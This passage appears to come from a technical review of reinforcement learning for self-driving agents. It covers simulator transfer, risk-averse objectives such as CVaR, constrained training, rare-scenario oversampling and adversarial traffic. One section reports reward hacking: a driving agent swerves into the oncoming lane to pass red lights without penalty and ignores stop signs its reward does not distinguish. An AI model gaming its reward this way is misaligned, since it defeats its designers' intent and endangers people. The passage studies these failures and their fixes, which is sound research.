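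Another disadvantage of testing with replayed drivers is that they cannot react. Each car follows its recorded path even if the agent is now in the way. Under BehaviorBench's fault rules, the agent is not at fault in most collisions when it is hit from behind, but it is at fault for closing in on a car ahead, even if that car has just cut in. The simulator also has no traffic lights or stop signs, so a recorded driver may have crossed a junction on a green light that the agent could not see.

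SMART had its best score in replayed traffic. This could be another effect of familiarity, since SMART trained on human driving. The lack of reactions from other vehicles may also help, because a planner that drives like the recorded human tends to stay where the other recorded drivers left room for it.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* compares two driving agents in the same replayed traffic. In 10,000 scenarios, an agent trained by pure self-play caused 213 collisions, while one trained with a small amount of human data caused 62. The first agent could therefore have avoided at least 70% of its collisions by driving differently. Part of the improvement may come from timing, since the second agent stayed closer to the recorded driver's position along the road, with an average error of 5.6 metres instead of 13.3.

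The same study also ran the test in reverse, training agents among replayed drivers and testing them among copies of themselves. The at-fault collision rate rose from 0.2–0.3% to 0.8–1.2%. Traffic that fails to react can't explain this rise, because the copies, unlike the replayed drivers, do react. Agents seem to adapt to the traffic they train with.

### Adding a rule-based planner

The hybrid planner uses PDM until all 15 of its proposals would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. It then simulates each of the self-play policy's most probable actions for one second and picks the best. This raised the score by 12 points in IDM traffic and 15 points in replayed traffic.

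The hybrid did not help in cautious traffic, where it scored 39.1, compared with 40.1 for the self-play policy alone. This difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, so the hybrid may be no worse there. PDM cannot change lanes, and Distelzweig and colleagues observe that hesitant cars block it. In a second set of 1,000 scenes, drawn at random, the hybrid beat the self-play policy in every kind of traffic, including cautious traffic.

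The hybrid also remains sensitive to the traffic around it. Its score drops 21.6 points from self-play traffic to replayed traffic, almost as much as the self-play policy's 22.4-point drop.

### Failures that the reward allows

An agent can also fail in a new simulator by doing what its training rewarded. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. The Tartu agent did this when it swung into the oncoming lane and got past a red light without a penalty. It could practise this manoeuvre in training, where it earned reward, so more training would tend to reinforce it. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red.

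Their agent also ignored stop signs. It lost no reward for passing one, because the map of Tartu does not distinguish stop signs from the far more common yield signs. The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

- In 62%, the agent had no other vehicle to give way to.
- In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the place the sign required.
- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

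The reward explains the first two groups, since the agent learned to avoid collisions and had no other reason to stop. The dangerous cases are harder to classify. Training penalized collisions, but the other driver in training was a copy of the agent that would often brake.

Sisask and colleagues conclude that their agent relies too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another vehicle was approaching. The agent and the approaching vehicle both braked in time, but then neither moved. Such standoffs and stops in the middle of tight turns left the agent blocked in 17% of scenarios. It also failed to yield at a four-way stop in two of its 15 collisions with other vehicles.

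An engineer can distinguish a reward failure from a novelty failure by repeating the behaviour in the training simulator and calculating its return. Driving round the red line earns more than waiting, so the failure comes from the reward. Stopping halfway through a turn earns less than completing it, so the reward already favours the right behaviour and the agent probably stops because such turns are unfamiliar. For a standoff, the engineer can put a copy of the agent in the other car. If the two copies resolve it, the problem is the unfamiliar driver.

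An agent does not always exploit a loophole in its reward. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way. Its agent still ran almost no red lights in CARLA, and they do not know why.

### The case for scale and varied training

Gigaflow is the main evidence that self-play can prepare an agent for unfamiliar traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained one policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, then tested it on three benchmarks without further training. It beat the best earlier agents on all three, although each of those agents had been specialised for a single benchmark.

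Gigaflow's training was much more varied than the BehaviorBench policy's. The simulator stretched, sheared and mirrored its eight maps, and gave each driver its own size, destination and reward weights. An agent could not observe the other drivers' weights, so it had to cope with both careful and reckless drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues credit these varied rewards with narrowing the gap they found. They used a policy of this kind to drive traffic but did not score it as a planner, so BehaviorBench does not test their explanation. Gigaflow also trained for ten times as many steps as the BehaviorBench policy, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of scale.

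Each of the three benchmarks changed some conditions and left others familiar:

- CARLA brought new traffic, including pedestrians who dart into the road, and routes of 1 to 3 kilometres. The roads were familiar, because Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps.
- nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, brought real road layouts and imperfect observations. The other cars followed a version of IDM along the centre of their lanes.
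- Waymax, a simulator that uses the Waymo recordings, also brought real roads and imperfect observations. Its cars used IDM to set their speed along recorded paths.

Scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax last only 8 to 14 seconds, which leaves little time for small errors to grow. The policy collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and the researchers judged none of these collisions to be its fault. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting, and two from other vehicles running red lights.

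IDM traffic is also a weak test of how an agent deals with people. PDM, which cannot change lanes, scores 92 on nuPlan's standard scenarios but only 24 in IDM traffic on BehaviorBench. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, found that self-play helped little on nuPlan. Xiaomi still uses self-play for real-world deployment, arguing that rule-based and replayed cars do not respond as real drivers do and that nuPlan's IDM traffic does not reward better interaction.

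Sisask and colleagues found that a small amount of variation in training can determine whether a policy transfers at all. They altered each car's response to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10% in either direction, without giving the agent this information. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complex steering and acceleration dynamics.

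Even with it, the Tartu agents scored about 30 on one set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow's scored 93. Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger and learned from about 9,500 years of driving, compared with 57 and 630 years for the two Tartu models. But Gigaflow had also trained on CARLA's roads, and part of the Tartu agents' lower score comes from stop signs and red lights, so the comparison does not show how much scale contributed.

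### Transfer to new cities

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by behaviour cloning on recordings from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The same policy controlled every moving vehicle in the test. It reached its goal in time in 42% of cases. It failed after leaving the road in 36% of cases, while failures involving a collision made up only 3.9%.

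The researchers then let the policy practise by self-play on a map of Singapore, using no recordings of Singapore drivers. A penalty for departing from the Boston policy's choices kept its driving human-like. The average success rate over five runs rose to about 92%, and failures that involved leaving the road fell to 0.9%.

This result shows how quickly an agent can adapt once its designers add the new roads to training. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the cloned policy self-play practice only in Boston, then tested it on Singapore roads it had never seen. It did better than the policy without self-play, but its success rate levelled off far below that of the policy that had practised on the Singapore map.

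Gigaflow transferred better than the Boston policy to roads it had not seen, including places with left-hand traffic. Its mirrored maps may have helped, since mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. The Boston policy was trained on 3,200 recorded scenarios from one city, all with right-hand traffic. The two studies also differ in network, reward and amount of training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of varied maps.

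A map also leaves out much of what makes a city's traffic distinctive. Wang and colleagues say their method struggles to capture local driving culture and social conventions, along with kerbside parking and access areas missing from the map. Their test could not reveal most problems with local drivers, because the same policy drove every other moving car.

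## Training objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

In the lorry example, an agent that maximises its average return pulls out every time and occasionally crashes. A larger crash penalty could change this behaviour. Designers can also keep the same rewards and change the objective, either by averaging the return over only the worst episodes or by limiting how much unsafe behaviour the agent may show.

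### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Take the returns of many episodes and a small fraction α, such as 1%. The value at risk, q_α, is the return at the boundary between the worst α of episodes and the rest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within that worst fraction:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u du

Here R is the return of an episode, and the integral averages the value at risk over every level u from 0 to α. When no returns tie at the boundary, this equals E[R | R ≤ q_α], which is the form *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

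In the lorry example, 9,999 of every 10,000 episodes return +1 and one returns −999. The worst 1% consists of the crash and 99 successes. The value at risk is +1, so an agent that maximised it would ignore the crash. Their mean, the CVaR, is (99 − 999) ÷ 100 = −9. Staying behind the lorry always returns 0, so an agent that maximises CVaR stays behind. Using CVaR lowers the break-even penalty from 10,000 to 100.

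CVaR at level α is also the lowest average return that an opponent could cause by changing how often outcomes occur, if the opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. This makes the objective somewhat useful under distribution shift, because a policy's average return will be at least as high as its CVaR at 1% in any traffic where no kind of episode is more than 100 times as common as in training.

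The same factor of 1/α limits how much CVaR can help with very rare disasters. If α is 1%, a disaster that occurs in one episode in a million gets 100 times its former weight, which is still only 1/10,000 of the total. If the lorry manoeuvre caused a crash that rarely and the penalty were 1,000, its CVaR would be 1 − 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.9, and the agent would pull out. Such disasters would fill the whole tail only if α were one in a million, and training would then use only one episode in a million.

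### Training on the worst fraction of a batch

To maximise CVaR, the computer runs a batch of N episodes, finds the boundary q̂ between the worst fraction and the rest, and estimates the gradient from the episodes at or below it:

∇CVaR_α ≈ 1/(αN) × Σᵢ I[Rᵢ ≤ q̂] × (Rᵢ − q̂) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

The indicator I is 1 for an episode in the worst fraction and 0 for any other. The last sum is the change in network weights that would make the actions of episode i more probable. Since Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive for the episodes in that fraction, the update makes their actions less probable, most strongly for the worst episode, and never directly reinforces the actions of a good one.

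Greenberg and colleagues use batches of 400 episodes, so training on the worst 1% uses four episodes per batch. A disaster that happens once in a million episodes would appear in about one batch in 2,500, where it would make up a quarter of the episodes used. Their driving experiment ran for 500 batches, so such a disaster would have an 18% chance of appearing.

Glassner and colleagues use a similar method in imitation learning, updating the network only from the largest errors in each batch. Each of those samples shows what the expert did, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns only that an episode went badly and must find better actions itself.

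### Wasted samples and overlooked successes

Greenberg and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this method. It discards 95% to 99% of each batch at common risk levels. It can also overlook a successful strategy the agent has already tried, a problem they call blindness to success.

A small maze illustrates the second weakness. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes, and the agent loses an average of 32 points when it meets the guard. The expected loss from the guard is therefore 6.4 points, which is less than the agent would lose from the extra steps on the long path. As a result, the short path has the best mean return, but the long path has the best CVaR at 5%.

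The CVaR learner soon stopped taking the short path. By about the 15th batch, it was reaching the target by the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%. The worst 5% were mostly episodes in which the agent wandered until it had lost the full 32 points. Because these all had the same return, Rᵢ − q̂ was zero for each and the gradient vanished. The trained CVaR agent never reached the target and scored −32 every time, while an agent trained on the mean averaged 4 points overall and −63 in its worst 5% of episodes.

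A larger batch does not help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction β of episodes tie for the lowest return, and β is greater than α, the probability that the learner escapes within n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per batch, α at 5% and a quarter of episodes tied, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in 10 million. Larger batches make it even smaller.

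The proposed remedy, CeSoR, makes two changes to training. It starts with α at 100%, where the objective is the ordinary mean return, and lowers it to the target over the first 80% of the run, so the agent learns from successful episodes early on. It also uses a sampler that learns which conditions lead to low returns and produces them more often, with the episodes weighted to correct for the oversampling. In the maze, CeSoR took the long path and averaged 2 points overall and −7 in the worst 5% of episodes. Neither change worked alone. The agent went back to the short path when trained without the sampler, and it failed to learn from successful episodes when trained without the gradual schedule.

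In the driving experiment, the agent follows an erratic lead car for 30 seconds with a reaction delay of 0.7 seconds. The lead car chooses a new manoeuvre 20 times, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake each time, so about 4% of episodes contain one. CeSoR, targeting the worst 1% of episodes, cut the cost in that tail by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that the agent trained on mean return had. The confidence intervals reflect variation between episodes, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

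CeSoR requires at least partial control over the training conditions, such as a simulator's settings or the hours at which a real car collects data. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) instead adds to the objective a term that raises the value at risk, which lets the learner use every episode, including successful ones.

### Learning the spread of returns

In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the distribution of returns, not just the average, usually as a list of quantiles. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 quantiles.

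The critic learns each quantile through an asymmetric penalty. For the 5% quantile, the penalty per unit of error is 19 times as large when the estimate is too high as when it is too low. The estimate therefore settles at a level that only 5% of returns fall below.

A policy can then choose the action whose lowest quantiles have the highest average. Li and colleagues set the risk level at 25%, so the policy averages the lowest eight of 32 quantiles. Suppose pulling out at a junction has a mean return of 9 but averages −4 in the worst 25% of outcomes, while waiting has a mean of 7 and averages 5 in the worst 25%. An agent that maximises the mean would pull out, but this policy would wait.

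These quantiles describe the returns from the current situation, which helps with hazards that give some warning. A crash that happens in one drive in a million may have a 30% chance once the lorry ahead has started to swerve, and the lower quantiles will reflect that risk if the critic has trained on enough examples. A hazard without warning is harder to capture, because the lowest of 32 evenly spaced quantiles represents roughly the 1.6% level and a crash with a one-in-10,000 chance falls far below that.

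The agent also has to use the same rule in training as on the road. A critic trained alongside a mean-maximising policy predicts what will happen if the agent keeps maximising the mean, so its estimates are wrong for an agent that turns cautious. When Greenberg and colleagues switched to the cautious rule after training in their maze, the worst 5% of episodes averaged −39. With the cautious rule used from the start of training, the average was −32 and the agent still failed in the same way as before, so learning the full spread of outcomes does not fix blindness to success.

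A planner can weigh the worst outcomes when it compares whole trajectories. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes a planner that predicts how each candidate trajectory would turn out under several possible futures. It ranks the candidates by a score that combines the mean outcome, the average of the worst few outcomes and the variation in outcomes between futures.

### Putting a limit on the average cost

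Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from reward. The simulator reports a cost cₜ at each step, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a limit η on the expected total:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η, where D(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

In Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, the cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm to each road user. The usual method turns the problem into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

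L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(D(π) − η), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. The policy changes to increase L, which means increasing the reward minus λ times the cost. Then λ rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. λ acts as a crash penalty that training adjusts automatically, so the designer chooses an acceptable crash rate instead of guessing a penalty.

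However, D(π) is an expectation, like the return. Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 drives, and the agent crashes every time a lorry sheds its load, which happens in one drive in a million. Those crashes make up only a thousandth of the permitted collisions, so the agent can satisfy the constraint without learning to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* also warns that constraints on expectations still permit violations, especially early in training or under distribution shift.

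A stricter limit brings back the shortage of crash examples. If the limit is one crash per million drives, most batches contain no crash, so the penalty weight λ falls and the agent takes more risks until a crash occurs. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives this sparse signal as the main reason constrained methods often fail to eliminate violations.

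### Results in driving simulators

Li and colleagues compared several objectives at a simulated junction without traffic lights and trained each method three times. A violation is an episode that ends in a collision or a breach of traffic rules. A timeout is an episode in which the car makes too little progress. The dense test has 30 vehicles per kilometre instead of 20, and every episode is a left turn across traffic.

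| Agent | Violations, standard | Timeouts, standard | Speed, standard (m/s) | Violations, dense | Timeouts, dense | Speed, dense (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 21.1% | 3.5% | 8.5 | 35.3% | 3.3% | 8.7 |
| Distributional baseline | 14.6% | 4.6% | 8.3 | 21.6% | 7.1% | 7.7 |
| Lagrangian | 12.4% | 13.1% | 7.6 | 23.1% | 9.4% | 8.1 |
| CVaR at 25%, five critics | 10.1% | 0.1% | 7.8 | 15.5% | 1.2% | 7.5 |
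| The same with a safety filter | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.3 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 6.7 |

The CVaR agent had less than half the standard agent's violation rate in both tests. The evidence that it beats the distributional baseline is weak, because there were only three runs and the standard deviations in standard traffic were 2.0 and 5.3 points. The five critics probably don't explain the whole improvement, because an ensemble version of the standard agent still had violation rates of 15.2% and 28.5%. Adding the safety filter, which corrects the agent's actions as it drives, roughly halved the CVaR agent's violations.

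Another method in the comparison gave each state its own λ, so that the limit would hold in every state, not just on average. In standard traffic, it had slightly more violations (13.6%) and far more timeouts (22.1%) than the ordinary Lagrangian agent.

CVaR also did badly in a second study, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to cross junctions in CARLA. The study used three seeds and evaluated each policy three times at junctions it had not seen. Its agent has separate critics for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The agent rules out actions that are clearly worse for safety, then compares the rest on the next objective. When it used CVaR for these comparisons, it collided in 44.8% of episodes in the lightest traffic and 73.8% in the heaviest. An ordinary distributional agent collided in 24.8% and 53.8% of episodes in the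 same conditions. The CVaR version also covered less of its route in the lightest traffic (64.1% against 76.4%), partly because it crashed more often.

Abouelazm and colleagues attribute CVaR's weaker performance to the information lost when a single number replaces the whole distribution. Comparing all the quantiles instead, with the other settings unchanged, cut the collision rate to 21.7% in the lightest traffic. Both versions treated actions as equal if they differed by less than 0.4, a tolerance that may suit one measure better than the other. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using CVaR in this scheme than against CVaR in general.

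Hu and colleagues tested constrained training with five seeds per method. On a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, the collision rate was 18% with a Lagrangian constraint and 25% without it. The standard deviation was 13 percentage points for both agents, so the difference could be due to chance. Over 2,000 training episodes, the constrained agent averaged 454 collisions and the unconstrained agent 556. Their own method, which limits a risk predicted several steps ahead, had a 6% collision rate. It also adds a learned model of traffic and adjustable safety margins, so the improvement can't be credited to the constraint alone.

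The experiments test whether these objectives reduce common collisions. They show little about rare disasters, because all these agents fail far too often. When a standard agent fails in 21% of episodes, the worst quarter of its episodes consists mostly of ordinary failures, and a risk level of 25% multiplies the weight of those failures by at most four.

### Whether risk-averse agents drive too timidly

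A risk-averse agent can stay safe by hardly driving, which is a common objection to training agents this way. The collision rate alone is not enough to detect this. Li and colleagues tested agents with a rigid safety filter, and one of them had violations in only 4.6% of standard episodes, almost the same as their best agent, but timed out in 86.2%.

The drawback was much smaller for their CVaR agent without a filter, which drove 8% more slowly than the standard agent in standard traffic and 14% more slowly in dense traffic. It also reached its destination more often, in 89.4% of standard episodes compared with 75.4% for the standard agent. Lowering the risk level from 25% to 10% made the agent treat normal situations as dangerous and freeze.

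Agents can freeze partly because of how CVaR is defined. If an agent crashes in more than a fraction α of its drives, its worst fraction α consists entirely of crashes, so staying parked scores better however small the crash penalty is. With α at 1%, driving can't score better than parking until the agent crashes in fewer than one drive in 100, and agents early in training crash far more often than that. CeSoR avoids this problem by raising risk aversion gradually, keeping it low until the agent can drive.

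Timid behaviour can also result from a failure to optimise the objective. In the maze, the CVaR learner's −32 was much worse than the −7 available on the long path, even when judged by CVaR. In the driving experiment of Greenberg and colleagues, the plain CVaR learner stayed too far behind the leader and lost so much reward that its worst 1% of episodes scored below the mean-trained agent's worst 1%.

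The trade-off between average and worst-case performance was clearest in a task outside driving, where an agent rents servers to handle requests that occasionally surge. The plain CVaR learner always kept eight servers running, while CeSoR normally kept five and added more during a surge. Compared with the agent trained on average return, CeSoR cut the cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 44% and raised the average cost by 7%. A risk-averse agent can therefore keep most of its average performance if it can recognise danger and respond in time.

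### Outcomes that training never sampled

Even with a well-chosen risk level, an agent needs enough data about a hazard to avoid it. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows this in a toy driving task where the agent plans from a fixed set of recorded experience. The short route has a better average return than the safe detour but ends in a crash in about 27% of drives. When the data contained too few examples of the hazard, an agent that maximised CVaR underestimated the chance of a crash and took the short route. It switched to the detour once it had enough data to estimate that chance well.

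If the simulator cannot produce a scenario, collecting more data from it does not help. CVaR can multiply an outcome's share of training by up to 1/α, but this has no effect on outcomes that never occur in training. A distributional critic has no returns from the scenario to learn from, so any quantiles it predicts there are extrapolated from other scenarios. In constrained training, the scenario adds nothing to the average cost, so the penalty weight λ would be the same whether the agent would stop safely or crash every time.

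## Training on more of the rare scenarios

Conditional value at risk changes how much an already simulated episode counts in training. Designers can also give the agent more practice in the scenarios it handles badly by making the simulator produce them more often.

### Oversampling, with or without a correction

Suppose that pulling out in front of the lorry causes a crash only when the lorry driver is looking at a phone, which happens in one episode in 10,000. A designer could make the simulator produce distracted drivers in one episode in 100. To keep the original objective, the designer then multiplies each episode's influence on the update by

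w(s) = D(s) / Q(s)

where D(s) is the scenario's share of the original mix and Q(s) is its share of the new one. An episode with a distracted driver counts for 1/100, and any other episode for about 1.01. The expected return is the same as before, so the break-even penalty is still 10,000, but the agent has 100 times as many examples to learn from. Frank and colleagues and Ciosek and Whiteson both used corrections of this kind.

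Without the weights, the crash has a one in 100 chance and the break-even penalty falls to 100, so the agent becomes more cautious, as it would under CVaR at 1%.

The effect of oversampling on ordinary driving depends on what the agent can observe. If it can see that a lorry driver is distracted, it can stay behind that lorry and pull out in front of the others. The best choice in each case is then the same however often distracted drivers appear in training. If it can't tell which drivers are distracted, it has to treat all lorries alike, and oversampling will teach it to stay behind every one.

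### Replaying the agent's failures

The agent's own failures are one source of hard scenarios. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, trained an agent to follow another car on a straight road. After each round of training, they ran 8,192 test scenarios and stored them in a library. Half of the next round's training episodes came from this library, with the newest scenarios favoured, and the other half were drawn uniformly at random.

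The number of crashes depended on the method of choosing test scenarios. With scenarios from a regular grid, the final agent crashed in 328 of 1,000 risky situations. With random scenarios it crashed in 182, and with a search that narrows in stages toward dangerous cases, it crashed in 27. A rule-based driver using the IDM formula crashed in none, so all of the agent's crashes were avoidable.

Collisions in uniformly drawn scenarios also fell from round to round, so the extra practice did not make the agent worse there. But all the scenarios in the study, including the risky ones, differ only in four numbers: the two cars' starting speeds, the gap between them and the lead car's target speed. The risky scenarios therefore don't test for new kinds of failure.

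A curriculum chooses practice scenarios by how much the agent can learn from them. The method in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* favours scenarios that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, because attempts that all end the same way give almost no learning signal. The method therefore skips unavoidable crashes, along with avoidable ones that the agent has never yet avoided.

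### How CounterPlay repairs a failure

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, look for a successful way through scenarios that the agent keeps failing. They started with a self-play policy that had already trained on 100 billion transitions, where a transition is one decision by one car. The policy receives its reward weights as an input, so the same network can drive cautiously or aggressively on request. They then trained it on another billion transitions, using ordinary self-play together with this procedure:

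1. **Find a failure.** The simulator picks out a car that collides, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal within 9.1 seconds.
2. **Step back.** The simulator has saved its full state every half second. Within a window of 0.5 to 6 seconds before the failure, the method takes the critic's highest estimate of the return and its estimate at the failure, and finds the midpoint. If these are 8 and 2, the midpoint is 5, and the retry starts from the last saved state where the estimate was still at least 5.
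3. **Retry.** The same policy drives on from that state in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react. A sixth run keeps the original style for comparison.
4. **Check the result.** A retry qualifies only if the car reaches its goal safely and on time, and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that did not do so, or did so later, in the comparison run. The best retry then has to succeed again with fresh random draws.
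5. **Distil.** Training adjusts the policy so that, when asked to drive normally, it gives each action the probability that it had in the successful style.

About 41% of the searches found a qualifying retry, and 88% of those retries passed the second run. The distillation step can't include unavoidable crashes, because no retry would have succeeded.

Wei and colleagues tested the result on BehaviorBench, with eight kinds of traffic and three training runs per method. CounterPlay scored 66.6 on the interactive scenes, 7.9 points more than continued self-play with the same budget. Nine other ways of using that budget, including continued self-play, the curriculum and replay from shortly before a failure, scored within half a point of the starting policy's 58.5.

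The replay baseline restored the state 0.8 seconds before a failure and let ordinary training continue from there, but it gained nothing. When CounterPlay retried without changing the driving style, it scored only 59.8. The policy apparently had plenty of examples of these failures but lacked an example of success.

### Fewer timeouts, and about as many crashes

Most of the gain comes from cars that used to wait too long. The starting policy ran out of time in 23.1% of the interactive tests and caused a collision in 3.8%. CounterPlay fixed 45.9% of the timeouts, compared with 4.9% for continued self-play. This difference accounts for about 9.5 of the net gain of about 10.3 percentage points in completed drives. A timeout doesn't violate any safety condition, so the headline score is a poor measure of crashes.

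The table compares the policies under instructions to drive normally and to drive aggressively. The third policy learned to copy the aggressive style everywhere, without any search for failures.

| Policy | Score, normal | At-fault collisions, normal | Score, aggressive | At-fault collisions, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.5 | 3.8% | 69.9 | 4.4% |
| Continued self-play | 58.7 | 2.2% | 69.5 | 3.1% |
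| Copy of the aggressive style | 65.4 | 4.5% | 66.2 | 5.1% |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.6% | 73.6 | 1.9% |

Copying the aggressive style recovers most of the 7.9 points, but it causes more collisions. CounterPlay gets the higher score without that increase in collisions. In normal driving, it did cause slightly more collisions than continued self-play, but three training runs are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

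CounterPlay improved ordinary driving overall, scoring 7.7 points more than continued self-play on randomly chosen scenes. It lost some old skills, failing 4.9% of the interactive tests that the starting policy had completed, compared with 3.7% for continued self-play. The gains were largest in traffic that the policy had not trained with, at 10.0 points among replayed human drivers. The test scenes were also new, but the kinds of failure were the same as in training.

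### What this says about training longer

The flat baselines are only weak evidence that more self-play is useless after 100 billion transitions, because the extra training was just 1% of the original. If the score rose by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training, another 1% would add about 0.04 points, far too little to detect. The experiment did not test a tenfold increase, which would take another 900 billion transitions.

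Continued self-play also cut at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.2% and raised the score on random scenes by 1.4 points, gains that the interactive score doesn't reflect. They are large for 1% more training, and the gradually falling learning rate in this phase may explain part of them.

The comparison shows that targeted practice makes far better use of a small amount of training. It also suggests why some failures persist after so much training. A policy that nearly always waits at a junction rarely tries going, so it has little chance to learn that going would have worked.

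### An adversary that looks for weaknesses

Replay can only return to failures that have already happened. Adversarial training adds a second learner, which controls other traffic or disturbs what the agent observes, and which tries to make the agent fail. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* writes the objective as

max over θ of min over ψ in Ψ of J(π_θ, P_ψ)

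Here θ is the agent's network weights and ψ is the adversary's. P_ψ describes how traffic behaves under that adversary, Ψ is the set of adversaries the designer permits, and J is the agent's expected return. The adversary picks the traffic that lowers the return most, and the agent picks the policy that does best against it.

Choosing Ψ badly can ruin training. If a car may swerve into the agent from half a metre away, every action ends in the same crash, so the advantages are close to zero and the agent learns nothing about driving. If the adversary can hit any moving car but not a parked one, the agent learns to stay parked. Such crashes also inflate the failure count in a test.

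The paper's method, ADV-0, discourages such attacks by keeping the adversary close to normal traffic. The ideal adversary chooses a path Y in a traffic scene X with probability

P*(Y | X) = (1/Z) × P_prior(Y | X) × exp(−J(π_θ, Y)/τ)

P_prior is how likely ordinary traffic is to take the path, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The temperature τ sets how much a path's harm to the agent raises its probability. With τ at 0.1, if two paths are equally common in ordinary traffic, the adversary is about 2.7 times as likely to take the one that lowers the agent's return by 0.1 more.

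A model of ordinary traffic generates several possible paths for the adversary. ADV-0 estimates the harm of each by comparing it with the agent's recent drives through the same scene, which takes much less computation than simulating every path. It samples one path for the agent to train against and adjusts the traffic model to favour the more harmful path in each pair, so the adversary keeps changing as the agent improves. A sampling temperature of 0.1 worked best. Near zero, the adversary always chose the most harmful path and the agent learned less, probably because the attacks were too hard for it early on. At 5.0, the attacks were close to random variation.

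### What ADV-0 achieved

The experiments used scenes from the Waymo recordings and six reinforcement learning algorithms, with five training runs each. CAT is an earlier adversarial method that chooses paths by their probability of causing a collision. SAGE and a heuristic attack also generate hostile traffic. The table gives the percentage of test drives that ended in a crash, averaged over the algorithms.

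| Traffic in the test | Trained with ADV-0 | ADV-0, adversary not learning | Trained with CAT | Trained on recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 15.9 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| ADV-0 attacks | 28.9 | 31.7 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| CAT attacks | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 36.8 |
| SAGE attacks | 26.3 | 27.0 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| Heuristic attacks | 21.7 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 31.0 |

In ordinary recorded traffic, ADV-0 agents crashed less than agents that had trained on such traffic, and they completed 74% of the route on average, compared with 69%. They also did better under attacks from methods they had not trained against. The average crash rate fell by 8 percentage points, about 2 of which came from letting the adversary learn. Even the best agents crashed in about one in six drives without any attack, so these results provide little evidence about agents that fail once in a million drives.

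Another test used real recordings of rare, dangerous moments, such as those with a time-to-collision below 0.4 seconds. When the other traffic could react, ADV-0 agents had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for agents trained on recorded traffic. The near-miss rate excludes actual collisions, but the average minimum time-to-collision also improved, from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds.

None of these tests includes a hazard as unlike the training scenarios as a burning lorry, and ADV-0 would not create one. The formula for its ideal adversary multiplies the harm of a path by the path's probability in ordinary traffic, so a path with zero probability there keeps zero probability. Such an adversary can make rare scenarios common, but it cannot produce scenarios that its traffic model leaves out.

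The paper also proves a lower bound on the agent's return in real traffic, provided that real traffic stays close enough to the traffic model:

J(real) ≥ J(adversarial) − (γ × V_max × √2 / (1 − γ)) × √KL

V_max is the highest possible value of a state, and KL measures how much the adversary differs from ordinary traffic. With γ at 0.99 and a KL of only 0.01, the subtracted term is 14 times V_max. Almost any outcome would satisfy the bound, so the evidence for ADV-0 has to come from the experiments.

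### What the adversary should want

ADV-0's adversary is trained to lower the agent's total return, so it can also find traffic that makes the agent stall or leave the road. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, argue against this zero-sum arrangement. An adversary rewarded for slowing the agent down may learn to obstruct it harmlessly rather than endanger it, so they reward theirs only for safety failures such as collisions.

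Their adversary corrupts the agent's observations but can attack only a limited number of times per episode, so it has to wait for critical moments. Because this makes attacks scarce in the data, the agent stores ordinary and attacked experience separately and draws on both. At the default settings, the agent collided in 3.67% of drives under attack, 46% less than the baselines. ADV-0's broader goal seems better suited to finding unknown weaknesses, and the narrower goal to reducing crashes.

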